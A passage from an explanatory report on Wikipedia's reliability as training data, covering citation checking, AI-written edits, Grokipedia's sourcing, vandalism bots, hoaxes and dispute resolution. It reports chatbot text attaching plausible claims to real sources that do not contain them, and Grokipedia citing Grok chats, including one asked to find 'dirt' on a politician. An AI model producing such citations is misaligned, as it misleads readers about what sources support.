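Neither RN nor RR involves opening the sources, so an article could score perfectly on both even if none of its sources contained the claims attached to them. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that roughly 30% of claims in the main text of biographies were unsupported. Editors often leave introductions without citations because they are supposed to summarise the article below, but the paper found that about 22% of the claims in them had no support there.

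Software can help to find unsupported claims. An early system was SIDE, which Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, built before chatbots came into wide use. It worked as follows:

1. SIDE took the sentence before a citation, together with some earlier sentences, the section title and the article title.
2. It searched 134 million web pages in two ways, by keywords and by numerical representations of meaning.
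3. A neural network scored passages from the existing source and from the search results for how well they supported the claim. A source's score was that of its best passage.
4. If a search result scored higher than the existing source, SIDE recommended it as a replacement.

The researchers trained the network on millions of existing Wikipedia citations to rank the source that editors had chosen above other search results. This method assumes that editors usually choose well, but it meant the researchers didn't need to collect examples of bad citations.

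The test of SIDE mixed citations that editors had tagged as failing verification with citations from featured articles, which editors have selected as Wikipedia's best. At a setting that caught 15% of the failed citations, about 90% of SIDE's warnings were correct. A much simpler method, flagging web addresses that pointed to a general page such as a newspaper's homepage, also did surprisingly well.

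The researchers asked people to compare sources for 2,016 claims on which SIDE scored its own suggestion above the existing citation. For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their claims, people preferred the suggested replacement 70% of the time, but they often disagreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the test included only claims for which SIDE had found a higher-scoring source, the result can't be used to estimate how many Wikipedia citations are bad. Work on the idea has continued, and a developer has built a prototype that extracts claims from an article, downloads the sources and uses a small language model to check whether they match, according to Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker.

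Text from chatbots has made such checks more urgent. Wiki Education, a US non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how, in 2025, staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them (6%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

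The usual problem in the flagged articles was a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification in this way, and in most of the flagged articles, almost every cited sentence failed. The reviewers had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles.

Wiki Education did not similarly review a sample of unflagged articles, so its figures need a baseline from elsewhere. The share of failing articles is a poor basis for comparison, as it was for medical errors. If 30% of ordinary claims lack support, as in the biographies, the same formula gives an article with ten cited claims a 97% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. A failure rate of two-thirds would then be unremarkable, unless the reviewers set a stricter standard for failure. The finding that nearly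 every cited sentence failed is much stronger evidence, because that rate is far above 30%.

Wiki Education responded by checking participants' edits almost in real time with the detector Pangram, whose maker donated the service. In autumn 2025, Pangram flagged text that 5% of participants had added to live articles. Staff had expected about 25%, based on the earlier trend. They had the flagged text removed but allowed it back if an instructor could find each fact in the cited source. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline restricting AI-written text, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*.

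Better models have not removed the problem. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) is Wiki Education's report on a panel held that September. In it, Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to link a specific claim to a specific source. An art historian on the panel had found a verification failure in every flagged text he checked. Both drew on experience with student work rather than a controlled test of the latest models, but their accounts suggest that a citation is now weaker evidence than it used to be that a writer has read the source.

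### Grokipedia's sources

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, shows what can happen to similar articles under different rules. Its text comes from the chatbot Grok, which adapted many of the articles from Wikipedia but doesn't have to follow Wikipedia's list. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within three days of the launch and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title.

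| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Citations to domains with an independent score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to find dirt on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia used the answer as a source for its article about him.

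The share of citations is a fairer measure than the share of articles, because Grokipedia's articles were longer and cited about twice as many sources. It is also hardly surprising that Wikipedia does better by the standards of its own editors. For this reason, Triedman and Mantzarlis added scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had derived from several expert ratings of news sites. The difference was smaller on this measure but pointed in the same direction. Neither measure covers most of the citations. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, but did this research independently.)

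However, nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains were academic, compared with two for Wikipedia, which relied more on news. Grokipedia's problems were also concentrated in articles without a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. About 56% of its articles carried the notice, and these stayed close to the original. Among the rest, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of their Wikipedia counterparts. On controversial topics, the figure for Grokipedia was 21.7%.

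Other comparisons used smaller samples. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted almost 60,000 sources from 72 pairs of articles into eight categories and also found that the two sites rely on different kinds of authority. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reviewed passages in which Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia and found new statements that were unreferenced, unsupported by their citations, misleading or opinionated. Findings on the number of citations conflict. *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study with the opposite result to Triedman and Mantzarlis's count, perhaps because the researchers used another sample or allowed for length.

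These figures may be out of date. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had all examined version 0.1 and that version 0.2 is much less wordy. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the sourcing rules, because Grokipedia replaced the human editors at the same time. It does show that a system can start from Wikipedia's text, add many more citations and end up with worse sources on average, so counting citations is a poor way to judge reliability. English Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

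### Is the list politically biased?

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wants editors to abolish what he calls "source blacklists". In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recounts Sanger's argument that editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid right-wing outlets such as The Federalist and The Epoch Times out of partisanship. Other American conservatives have made the same demand.

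Defenders of Wikipedia's perennial sources list reply that it also contains left-wing outlets. Its entry for Occupy Democrats records a clear consensus in 2018 to treat the outlet like the Daily Mail, so editors can cite it for its opinions but not for facts. A few such cases can't prove that editors apply the same standard to both sides. The ratings of The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph are better evidence. Both have conservative opinion pages, yet editors rate them as generally reliable, so a conservative outlook alone evidently doesn't disqualify a newspaper. The verifiability policy also separates bias from reliability, since editors may use biased sources but should summarise them neutrally.

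Baigutanova and colleagues cite research in which independent experts largely agreed on the reliability of news sites. This makes it less likely that the list reflects only the tastes of Wikipedia's editors, although the experts could share some of the editors' political leanings.

Yang and Colavizza (2022) found a moderate but systematic liberal tilt in the news sources that English Wikipedia cites. But they could assign a political score to only 16.6% of 29 million citations and a reliability rating to only 10.4%, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. That paper advises against drawing conclusions about whole articles from such a subset, partly because citations differ in purpose and importance. For example, an editor may cite a partisan site only to document what it published.

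Some disputes over the list are not between left and right. In 2024, after a two-month discussion with 120 participants, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but reliable on most other topics. More than 40 Jewish organisations protested. The participants were volunteers who chose to take part, so a different group might have decided differently. The arguments and the decision are public, but critics object that nobody knows who such editors are or what qualifies them.

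The number of right-wing outlets in the lower categories doesn't show whether Wikipedia's editors are biased. Editors could be prejudiced against these outlets, or more of the outlets could have poor fact-checking. To find out, researchers would have to measure each outlet's error rate independently of Wikipedia's ratings. If right-leaning outlets received lower ratings than left-leaning ones with the same error rate, the charge of bias would be justified.

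## How are vandalism and other bad edits removed?

Rating sources doesn't help against an edit that changes a claim but keeps its source. Suppose one person replaces the introduction of Wikipedia's Eiffel Tower article with insults, and another changes the opening year from 1889 to 1899 and keeps the footnote. Wikipedia's bots and volunteers are good at removing the insults but much worse at removing the wrong year, an error that a language model could learn as a fact.

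People made about 4.5 million edits a month to English Wikipedia in 2025, or 1.7 per second. Volunteers can't study each one, so programs sort edits by how suspicious they look, and volunteers concentrate on the most suspicious ones.

### From the edit filter to the last reader

Edit filters check edits before publication. Experienced editors write them as rules, for example against particular swear words, and the software can refuse a matching edit, warn the person making it or tag it for inspection. Such a rule may well stop insults, but it can't stop someone from inserting an incorrect year, because editors constantly replace one year with another for good reasons.

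On the English edition, a volunteer-maintained bot called ClueBot NG checks edits that pass the filters. It scores them with a machine-learning model and automatically reverts likely vandalism. Only nine Wikipedias have had a volunteer-maintained bot of this kind, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*. Each bot depends on a volunteer with the technical skill to run it, who becomes a single point of failure (Lo and Walton, 2024, *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development*). When the Foundation began its comparison, the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025, and the Portuguese one had apparently stopped in 2020.

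The Foundation therefore built Automoderator, which does the same job for any edition whose community asks for it. Local administrators decide how cautious it should be and can switch it off. Before it launched, editors could use a spreadsheet to compare their verdicts on edits with Automoderator's. The Spanish edition has since replaced its bot with Automoderator.

Human patrollers then go through recent changes, usually starting with those a model has scored as most likely to be bad. Other editors keep watchlists, which show them every change to the articles they follow. Finally, a reader may notice a mistake and correct it.

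The wrong year would probably get as far as the watchlists. Many editors follow the article on the Eiffel Tower, and one of them would see the changed digit and could check the source. An article on a village church may have no active followers, so the same edit could stay until a knowledgeable reader noticed it.

### What a revert-risk model learns

Automoderator uses a revert-risk model, which estimates how likely it is that someone will revert an edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe one that covers 47 languages. It processes an edit in four steps:

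1. A program compares the old and new versions of the article. It extracts the passages that the editor inserted, removed or changed, and counts the changes to text, references, tables and so on.
2. Four small language models, all adapted from a multilingual version of BERT, score the insertions, the removals, the changed passages and the article's title. The title matters because people revert edits to some pages far more often than to others.
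3. Since one edit can change several passages, the program takes the average and the highest score of each kind.
4. A final classifier combines these scores with the size of the edit, the language and, in some versions, information about the editor. It outputs a probability between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the system on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on the following week. Nobody had to label these edits as good or bad, because the revision history already recorded which ones other editors had reverted. These labels are noisy, however. In an edit war, two sides keep undoing each other's work, so about half of the reverted edits may be honest repairs. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore discarded any revert that the next edit undid.

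Their model outperformed ORES, the system patrollers used at the time. ORES relied partly on lists of rude and informal words, which don't exist for every language, and was biased against new and unregistered editors. Earlier research had identified automated rejection as a significant reason newcomers leave Wikipedia. To reduce this bias, the researchers trained one version only on edits by unregistered users, so that the model could not learn to treat the lack of an account as a warning sign.

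A revert-risk model still predicts which edits editors tend to revert, not which edits are false. The change from 1889 to 1899 alters one digit in an ordinary sentence, and none of the four steps involves looking up the date. The researchers also left out edits that create new pages, so the model was not designed to catch an entirely made-up article.

### The cost of catching more

Any tool that reverts edits automatically needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more bad edits but also reverts more good ones. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits are bad, a tool that catches half of the bad edits and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones makes 2,500 correct reverts and 950 wrong ones. The table compares this with a stricter and a looser threshold, using invented but plausible rates.

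| Threshold | Bad edits caught | Good edits flagged | Correct reverts | Wrong reverts | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.1% | 1,500 | 95 | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 1% | 2,500 | 950 | 28% |
| Loose | 80% | 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 54% |

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of good edits that the tool flags, so it is 1% at the medium threshold. Yet 28% of the reverts at that threshold are wrong, because good edits are so much more common than bad ones. If b is the share of all edits that are bad, c the share of bad edits caught and f the false positive rate, then:

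share of reverts that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb]

To reduce this share to 1% while still catching half of the bad edits, the tool would have to revert no more than about 25 of the 95,000 good ones, a false positive rate of 0.027%.

In their work on Automoderator, the Wikimedia Foundation's staff define "false positive rate" differently, as the percentage of a bot's reverts that someone other than the original editor later undoes. They found rates of 6.2% for the bot on the Simple English edition and 1.7% for the Romanian one. This figure is easy to compute but will be too low if nobody notices the wrong reverts. An unregistered newcomer whose good edit disappears may give up, and perhaps nobody will ever restore it. If other editors undid only 200 of the 950 wrong reverts at the medium threshold, the Foundation's method would give 200/3,450, or 5.8%, although 28% of the reverts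 were wrong.

The Simple English test also shows how badly a threshold can transfer from one edition to another. Staff had estimated from the Indonesian edition that a threshold of 0.87 would produce about 1% errors. When they applied it to 4,508 Simple English edits from the last week of January 2026, they found that Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them. In reality, people and bots had reverted 509. So even if Automoderator had caught all 509, about one in eight of its reverts would have hit an edit that everyone else had left alone. A staff member doubted that the edition's editors were missing many bad edits and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that edition. (The existing bot had reverted only about 32 edits that week, so its 6.2% seems to represent just two mistakes.)

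Administrators who use the multilingual model can choose any threshold from 0.85 to 1. In *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*, the Wikimedia Foundation advises them to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it as they review the errors. Ukrainian editors turned Automoderator off after examining the mistakes it made with an earlier model. A data curator who sets one cut-off score for web pages in fifty languages risks similar mistakes, usually without a community in each language to report them.

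### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped

A bot's contribution is hard to measure while it is running, because people might have caught the same edits a little later. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as a natural experiment and compared the speed of reverts with and without the bot.

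The time to revert an edit almost doubled during ClueBot NG's outages. Editors also reverted a significantly smaller proportion of the edits made in those periods at first, but eventually caught up. Other bots and people, working with or without special patrolling software, could do ClueBot NG's job, but far more slowly.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of articles with and without bots, since the outages probably had nothing to do with how much vandalism was arriving. But there were only four outages, all on one edition fifteen years ago. The result also doesn't measure how many bad edits were never reverted, with or without the bot, because time to revert can only be calculated for edits that were reverted.

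A delay matters to a curator because it affects how many bad edits a snapshot contains:

bad edits in a snapshot = bad edits arriving per hour × average number of hours each one lasts

If 200 bad edits arrive every hour, a snapshot contains about 200 of them if they last an hour on average, and about 400 if they last two. A curator who took a snapshot during a long outage could therefore have captured more vandalism than one who waited a month. The amount would less than double if the outage mainly delayed the quick reverts, because a few edits that last for years can account for most of the average lifetime.

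### Slower repairs

Most problems in articles are less obvious than vandalism. Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues (2025), in *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, studied 4,473 cases in which someone had detected a quality problem in an article, and measured the time until its resolution. They used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each factor stretches or shrinks a waiting time:

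log(cleanup time) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Here each x is a factor, such as the number of contributors. If the coefficient b for contributors were −0.1, one more contributor would multiply the cleanup time by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9.

Problems disappeared faster when more people edited the article, whether or not they had worked on it before. The number of bots made no difference on its own, but cleanup was slower when an article had more contributors and fewer bots, especially if the contributors were new to it. Cleanup also took longer when editors cited policies to justify their changes, and extra contributors helped more when editors cited policies less often.

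The finding about bots is compatible with the one from the outages because ClueBot NG finds and removes vandalism in a single step, whereas Mindel and colleagues measured time only from when someone had found the problem. A bot can't do much about, say, a one-sided paragraph that an editor has already pointed out. The findings also don't show that citing policies slows editors down. Editors probably cite policies mostly when they disagree, and disagreements take longer to resolve anyway.

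How many people see a problem also depends on how often the page is viewed, not just on how long the problem lasts. Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, counted the views that each version of an article received. They found that the chance of a typical page view showing a damaged article was small but increasing. A popular page gets many views in a few minutes, but it also has many people who can repair it.

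Giving the most-read articles the most attention serves readers better than it serves training data. A corpus normally includes each article once per copy of Wikipedia, however many people read it, so an error on a page with ten visitors a month gets as much weight as one on a page with a million. Wikipedia's accuracy per article, which is what matters for training, could therefore be considerably worse than its accuracy per page view.

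### The hoaxes that survive

Hoaxes are the clearest example of errors that escape detection. A hoax article describes a person, event or thing that doesn't exist, and its author has tried to make it look genuine. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined more than 20,000 hoax articles from Wikipedia's history and measured how long each one lasted, how many readers it had and how often other websites cited it.

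Most hoaxes had little impact. According to the summary in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), editors detected 92% within a day, and only 1% lasted more than a year. But the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to remain. Hoaxes also had less traffic than genuine articles and fewer links to other Wikipedia pages in their text. Both results fit the idea that plausible falsehoods last longest where few people look. Patrollers examine new pages soon after they appear, and hardly anyone has a reason to recheck a hoax they missed.

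The 1% is also a minimum, because Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that someone had exposed, not those still in the encyclopedia.

For a curator, the rare survivors matter more than the 92%. Imagine 1,000 hoaxes that follow this pattern, with invented average lifespans for each group:

| Group | Number of hoaxes | Average lifespan | Total days online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found within a day | 920 | Half a day | 460 |
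| Found within a year | 70 | 30 days | 2,100 |
| Found later | 10 | 2 years | 7,300 |

The ten longest-lived hoaxes account for 74% of all the days that hoaxes spent online, so about three-quarters of the hoaxes in an average snapshot would come from the 1% that lasted more than a year. Wikipedia removes ordinary hoaxes quickly, which keeps the total low, but the ones that remain are mostly convincing. This is a reason for caution about treating a text's persistence as a sign that it is trustworthy.

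Twenty thousand hoaxes over about fifteen years is a small number for an encyclopedia with millions of articles. False sentences in otherwise genuine articles are probably a larger problem, and they are harder to count because no one keeps a list of them.

### Text written by AI

Chatbot text can get past most of these defences because it is polite, fluent and correctly formatted. Editors used to decide how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Sage Ross of Wiki Education argues that AI has made this signal unreliable. AI has also made manipulation easier, since people promoting a product or cause no longer need to learn Wikipedia's neutral tone. Even obscure articles have become targets, because new edits to them soon show up in chatbots' answers.

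Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at the French research institute Inria, co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for AI-generated text. Lebleu described their work to IEEE Spectrum in October 2026, in an interview summarised by the automated French news site Le Fil IA in *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). In December 2023, several editors noticed that strange new articles shared phrases such as "stands as a testament" and often ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles don't normally have. By 2025, the signs had become subtler and were weak evidence on their own. Volunteers now also look at editors' behaviour; for example, someone who publishes five articles of several thousand words within five minutes is unlikely to have written them.

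To estimate the scale of the problem, Lebleu worked with the company behind Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses. Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on the English edition as AI-generated at the end of 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Princeton researchers found in 2024 that over 5% of new English pages contained significant AI-written text, according to Critical Playground's *Wikipedia vs. the Machines*. These figures cover only new pages, so they don't measure the share of AI text in the whole encyclopedia, most of which is older. Some of the drafts that Pangram flagged may also never become articles.

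As in Wiki Education's review, Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT, so Lebleu considers its estimate very cautious. This is a reasonable argument, though it assumes that the detector is equally good at recognising what people write today, including people who have picked up the style of chatbots. If the detector has no false positives, then:

true share of AI text = flagged share / share of AI text that the detector catches

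If Pangram caught 80% of AI text at the end of 2025, the true share was 25%. If newer chatbots then reduced its detection rate to 60%, it would have flagged only 15% in early 2026, even if the true share had not changed. Lebleu likewise says nobody knows whether the fall came from new rules or from models that Pangram could not yet recognise.

#### From quick deletion to a general ban

English Wikipedia's editors have tightened the rules in several steps. In August 2025, they extended speedy deletion to unreviewed AI-generated articles. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* (heise online) explains that deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. An administrator can now remove one immediately if it contains unmistakable traces of a chatbot. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, the evidence that counts includes leftover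 replies to the user, odd technical markers and references that don't exist or make no sense. Administrators must first rule out innocent explanations such as a typo or a dead link. A high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for speedy deletion.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors accepted a general ban on AI-generated text. They had been overwhelmed by disputes over such text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline only prohibited generating new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The new one also covers existing articles, and it had overwhelming support among more than 40 participants.

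Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content, and they may use one for translations under separate rules. Style alone can't justify sanctions against an editor under the guideline, because some people naturally write like chatbots.

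Since 24 September 2026, the English edition has also had a feature called LLM Paste Check, which 林 describes. During editing, it recognises longer passages pasted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The editor can then remove the text or keep it and give a reason. The feature depends on hidden information copied with the text, so it misses text that lacks it, and it doesn't check whether the text is true.

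#### Removing edits without checking each one

A chatbot can write a passage in minutes that takes a volunteer days to verify. In the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French sources that had little to do with the subject. The French one was about a different creature. Someone had to find and read both sources to discover this. Software can do some of this checking, but it also makes mistakes.

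Editors have responded with a rule that lets them remove text without examining it first. Under Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline, they can revert a whole series of one person's edits if these conditions apply:

- The person is blocked for using AI, is inactive, has admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup, or is the subject of a discussion in which editors agreed on presumptive removal.
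- If there is a block, the person has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
- The edits match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated.

Articles that the person wrote almost alone go through a special deletion process. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the page.

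The guideline treats edits from before 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, as very unlikely to be AI-generated. The date is a crude criterion, but a forger can't easily get around it because Wikipedia's software records the time of each edit. Unlike detectors, the cut-off doesn't need updating for each new model. However, it can't help sort the text written since then, most of which is still human-written if Pangram's estimates are roughly right.

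Presumptive removal inevitably deletes some accurate sentences. Anyone can restore them, but must first review the text and its sources closely and then take responsibility for the content. This shifts the work from the editors cleaning up to those who want to keep the text. It resembles the burden of proof in the verifiability policy, but editors apply it to a person's whole output instead of a single claim. The approach makes sense when most of that output is bad and checking it takes a lot of work. It would be much harder to defend for someone who had used a chatbot for one article in fifty, so the guideline requires a matching pattern as well as a suspect author.

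## How are disputes settled, and does that improve articles?

Reverting an edit settles a dispute only when nearly everyone agrees that the edit is bad. When two groups of sincere editors disagree, each can keep undoing the other's work, so Wikipedia's communities have developed procedures for ending arguments. These procedures often fail to produce a decision, and on the Croatian edition a few administrators controlled them for almost a decade. Politically mixed groups of editors tend to write better articles, but nobody has shown that the mixture is the cause.

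### From the first revert to arbitration

In July 2022, editors of English Wikipedia fought over the definition of a recession. A popular rule of thumb is that a country is in recession once its output has shrunk for two quarters in a row. The Biden administration preferred a broader definition, and right-wing commentators accused the editors of following its lead. According to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, the accusations set off further edit warring.

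After a revert, the editor who wants the change is supposed to argue for it on the article's talk page instead of making it again. To limit edit wars, Wikipedia allows each person at most three reverts on the same page within 24 hours, not counting reverts of obvious vandalism. An administrator can block someone who makes a fourth, even if that person's version is correct. Administrators can also protect a page, and in this case they stopped new users from editing it. After 16 days of dispute, the remaining editors agreed to explain that the definition varies among scholars and in common usage.

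If they hadn't agreed, they could have asked for outside help. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes the options. A volunteer can give a third opinion, but only if exactly two editors disagree, which ruled it out for the article on recessions. On the dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteer moderators help larger groups with fairly simple disputes.

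A request for comment brings more people into a dispute. One editor puts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, and a bot adds it to public lists and notifies some of the editors who have volunteered for such discussions (2,360 when Zhang wrote). The discussion runs for 30 days by default. An editor who has not taken part can then close it with a written verdict. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer normally states whether there is a consensus for or against the proposal, or none, and gives the reasons in a few sentences. Anyone who objects can question the closer or ask administrators to review the decision.

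The last stage is arbitration. English Wikipedia's editors elect an Arbitration Committee, which rules on conduct but not on content. It could ban someone from editing articles about economics for persistent edit warring, but it would not decide what a recession is. No person or committee has the final say on an article's content, and editors can reopen a settled question if new sources appear or opinions change.

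### Arguments count for more than votes

The editor who closes a Wikipedia discussion judges consensus by weighing each side's arguments against Wikipedia's policies, so consensus requires neither a majority nor unanimity. Suppose nine editors want the article on recessions to give only the two-quarter rule but offer no reasons, while five cite economics textbooks with a broader definition. The closing editor can side with the five, because they have shown what reliable sources say.

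A simple count would also be easy to manipulate, since one person can open several accounts or recruit friends. Several frequent closers in Zhang's research said they therefore pay less attention to votes without a rationale or a basis in policy. Numbers still matter when both sides have good arguments, and about half of all requests for comment include a poll.

This method gives the closer considerable discretion, and the written explanation lets others check how the closer used it. Zhang found a list of 80 requests whose closures other editors had reviewed. The reviewers upheld 40% and changed 25%, for example by overturning the decision or reopening the discussion. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary closures, because people mostly ask for a review when they think the closer was wrong.

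### Attribution and due weight

Many disputes end when both sides accept a new wording. Under the neutrality policy, as quoted in Greenstein and Zhu's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, editors should "assert facts, including facts about opinions—but do not assert the opinions themselves." An editor can therefore write that many commentators define a recession as two quarters of falling output, while some economists also consider employment and incomes. Both sides can accept this sentence because it is true whichever definition is better. Editors who argued over gun control reached a similar settlement. Neither group persuaded the other, but they agreed on how to express each point of view.

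Editors must also decide how much space each view gets. Under the rule of due weight, this depends on how prominent the view is in reliable sources, not on how many editors hold it. If 18 of 20 reliable sources take one position, an article that gives the other position equal space is not neutral. A view with hardly any support in the sources may not belong in the article.

Attribution works for definitions, interpretations and opinions, but it is a bad way to settle a fact that someone can look up. A sentence saying that some people date the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1889 and others to 1899 would be worse than one that gives the right year. Due weight is only as good as the choice of sources, so the perennial sources list often affects the result of a dispute.

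### Why a third of requests have no recorded outcome

Zhang's thesis includes a study of requests for comment that Jane Im led, published in 2018. The researchers traced the edits of the bot that manages the requests and collected 7,316 of them from 2011 to 2017. They could determine how 7,087 had ended:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it with a written verdict | 4,086 | 57.7% |
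| An editor ended it informally, usually one of the participants | 672 | 9.5% |
| Nobody closed it, and the bot removed it from the lists | 2,329 | 32.9% |

To find out why so many requests go stale, the researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and read 40 requests without a formal closure. In 22 of these, a participant had commented on what was wrong with the discussion. In 14 of the 22, the problem was with the person who started the discussion, for example because they had asked an unclear or biased question. In four, the participants had bickered so much that newcomers could hardly follow the discussion. In the other four, nearly everyone agreed and a verdict seemed unnecessary.

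The other 18 contained no such clue, but the interviews suggest some reasons. Closers avoid subjects they don't understand or few people read about. They also avoid long and bitter discussions, partly because the losing side may hold the decision against them later. One closer had faced opposition over an old verdict when applying for a new role. A complicated request can take several hours to close, and in MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Zhang said that too few people are willing to do it. Of the 759 editors who had closed a request, 57% had done so only once, and one account had closed 352.

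The 32.9% somewhat overstates how many disagreements remain unresolved. In two of the four requests with obvious agreement, the participants had left and let the bot remove the tag, so the researchers' method counted these requests as stale. Requests with a formal verdict took 46 days on average, including 17 after the last comment. When a discussion produces no consensus, editors normally keep the existing text. A stale request can therefore leave a poor passage in place for a long time, and a snapshot taken in the meantime will contain it.

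The procedure is reasonably good at bringing in outsiders. On average, 56.5% of the participants in a request had never edited that talk page before. The researchers measured how often the procedure produces a decision, but not how good the decisions were or whether articles improved after them.

### Do politically mixed groups write better articles?

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied whether articles tend to be better when their editors disagree. They used the complete edit history of English Wikipedia up to December 2016 and selected about 21,000 articles on US politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science.

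They first gave each editor a political score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. People who had written little about either ended up near zero. The researchers then defined the polarisation of an article's editors as the variance of their scores:

polarisation = average of (editor's score − group's average score)²

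Two editors with scores of −0.5 and +0.5 have an average of 0 and a polarisation of 0.25. Two editors who both score 0 have the same average but a polarisation of 0. The polarisation measure therefore distinguishes groups of opponents from groups of moderates.

Finally, the researchers used a program that estimates which of six quality grades Wikipedia's editors would give an article. More polarised groups had better articles in all three subjects, even after they allowed for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 in politics and about 2 in social issues and science.

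The odds rise by a factor of 19 only with a one-unit increase in variance, which is very large. On a scale from −1 to +1, it would turn a group of identical editors into one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If both calculations use the same unit, an increase of 0.04 would multiply the odds by 19^0.04, or about 1.12, which is a modest improvement.

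A possible explanation comes from the talk pages, where polarised groups argued more, but about fewer topics and with less toxic comments. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. In Mindel and colleagues' data, citing policies was associated with slower repairs. These findings are compatible if a long argument delays a correction but eventually produces a better text.

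The link between politically mixed groups of editors and better articles is only a correlation. Editors choose what to work on, and those willing to work with political opponents may be more patient or more skilled. Good articles could also attract people from both sides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled groups of opponents might do no better than like-minded ones.

The measurements are rough, too. Among 28 American survey respondents, the correlation between the political score and stated party was just 0.35. The quality program assigned the right grade 63% of the time, and its grades were based on features of an article's content, with no fact-checking, so the finding is more relevant to how complete and well-made articles are than to whether their claims are true.

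Balance also seems important. In the same survey, some editors described trying to correct a biased article that a group of like-minded people was guarding. These conflicts were more hostile and often ended with someone getting banned.

### Does slant disappear as editors revise?

If argument makes articles more neutral, their political slant should shrink as people revise them. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu measured slant with 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other in 2005. They searched for these phrases in 70,668 Wikipedia articles on US politics and could score the 28,382 that contained at least one. An article's score is negative if it uses more Democratic phrases and positive if it uses more Republican ones.

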